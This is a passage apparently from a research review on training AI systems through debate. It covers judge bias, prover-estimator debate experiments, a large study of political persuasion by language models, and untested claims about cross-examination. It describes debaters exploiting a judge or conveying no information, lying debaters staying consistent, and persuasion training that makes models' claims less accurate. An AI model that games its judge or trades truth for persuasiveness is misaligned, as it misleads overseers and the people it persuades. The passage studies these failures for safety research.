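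The judge's own opinions could explain much of this. On average, it chose the same side of a question in 84.5% of these debates, regardless of which models were arguing. The debaters and the judge are all language models with similar training, so they may share many opinions. If so, a debater that defends its own belief is usually defending a view the judge already holds, and would win more often even if sincerity made no difference to its arguments. Researchers could separate the effect of sincerity from that of shared opinions by looking only at questions on which the debater and the judge disagree.

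Having an opponent didn't reliably keep these models arguing for what they believed either. When they could choose a side and the description of the judge clashed with their views, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed sides more often without an opponent, while the two OpenAI models did so more often with one. The judge also strongly favoured the second speaker in five of the six model pairings when debaters took turns. DeepMind's critic had a similar advantage because it could read the solution before choosing its attack.

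Guan and Hou trained models for prover-estimator debate, in which one debater breaks an argument into subclaims and the other states how likely each one is. They started both debaters from a version of Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters. Each debate concerned a proposed answer to a reading-comprehension question, and larger models labelled the subclaims true or false. The estimator's reward for each subclaim was

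−(y − p)²,

where p is its stated probability and y is 1 if the label is "true" and 0 if it is "false". This is another proper scoring rule, though it favours honesty only if the labels are right.

The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's reward was usually negative, and it behaved almost the same as the original model. In a sample debate from a three-billion-parameter version, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability close to 50%. An eight-billion-parameter version also failed to improve steadily after four days of training.

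Guan and Hou conclude that the debaters settled into strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed no information. But the prover hardly changed, so it can't have learned much of a strategy, honest or dishonest. Guan and Hou describe the failure as structural, but also list small models, short debates and poor subclaims among its likely causes. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about which policy a more capable debater would learn.

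### Persuasion without an opponent

Rewarding models for persuasion without an opponent can make them less accurate, whether they are persuading people or AI judges. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues, in three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. Each model had to argue for a fixed position in a conversation. The researchers asked people how much they agreed with that position before and after the conversation, and compared them with people who had no such conversation.

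The researchers used one method resembling best-of-n to make the models more persuasive. They trained a second model to predict which replies would change a person's opinion, then had it choose from at least 12 candidates at each turn. This increased the average change in opinion by 2.32 percentage points for two open models. They also told a model to use facts and evidence, which increased the average change from 8.34 points with a basic prompt to 10.60.

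With that instruction, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and fewer than 10 under other prompts. Hackenburg and colleagues evaluated the accuracy of 466,769 claims across the experiments and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A listener who can't check 25 claims during a short conversation may be impressed by their number, in which case a model gains more from adding another claim than from making sure it is true.

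It's unclear whether the missing opponent explains why this result differs from the debate results, because Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test a version with one. Their models also had assigned positions, and many of the issues were matters of opinion. DeepMind's comparison is better evidence that an opponent helps, because both versions used the same problems and judge, and the proposer could always choose its answer.

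### Training without cross-examination

None of these experiments let a debater question a saved copy of its opponent. In DeepMind's main experiment, the proposer wrote one solution and the critic responded once, so the proposer never had to keep a false story consistent across many questions. When the proposer could reply to the critic, it could also reinterpret an earlier step, and the critic had no saved answer to quote against it.

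Only Guan and Hou used recursion in their debates. They kept it shallow to save computation and didn't include deliberately obfuscated arguments. In DeepMind's version, the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, even if the debaters disputed only one step. The answer might be right even if the critic found a real flaw in the reasoning, so the judge could have to solve the whole problem itself, which recursion is supposed to make unnecessary.

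Kenton and colleagues also looked for the unstable play that Barnes and colleagues feared, by matching proposers and critics from different points in training. They saw no clear cycles. The critic seemed to stop improving about a quarter of the way through training, and the proposer at around 40%. But Barnes and colleagues were worried about a liar that has to agree with saved copies of itself, and this game didn't include such copies, so it can't test that worry.

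The claim that honest answers are easier to keep consistent remains untested in debate training. A direct test would train two copies of a model, one with cross-examination and one without, on questions where researchers have already measured the model's beliefs and where a lie would conflict with many other facts. If the claim is right, the copy trained with cross-examination should stop giving answers it believes are false sooner than the other copy. If it learns to lie consistently instead, it will contradict itself less often but keep giving those answers.
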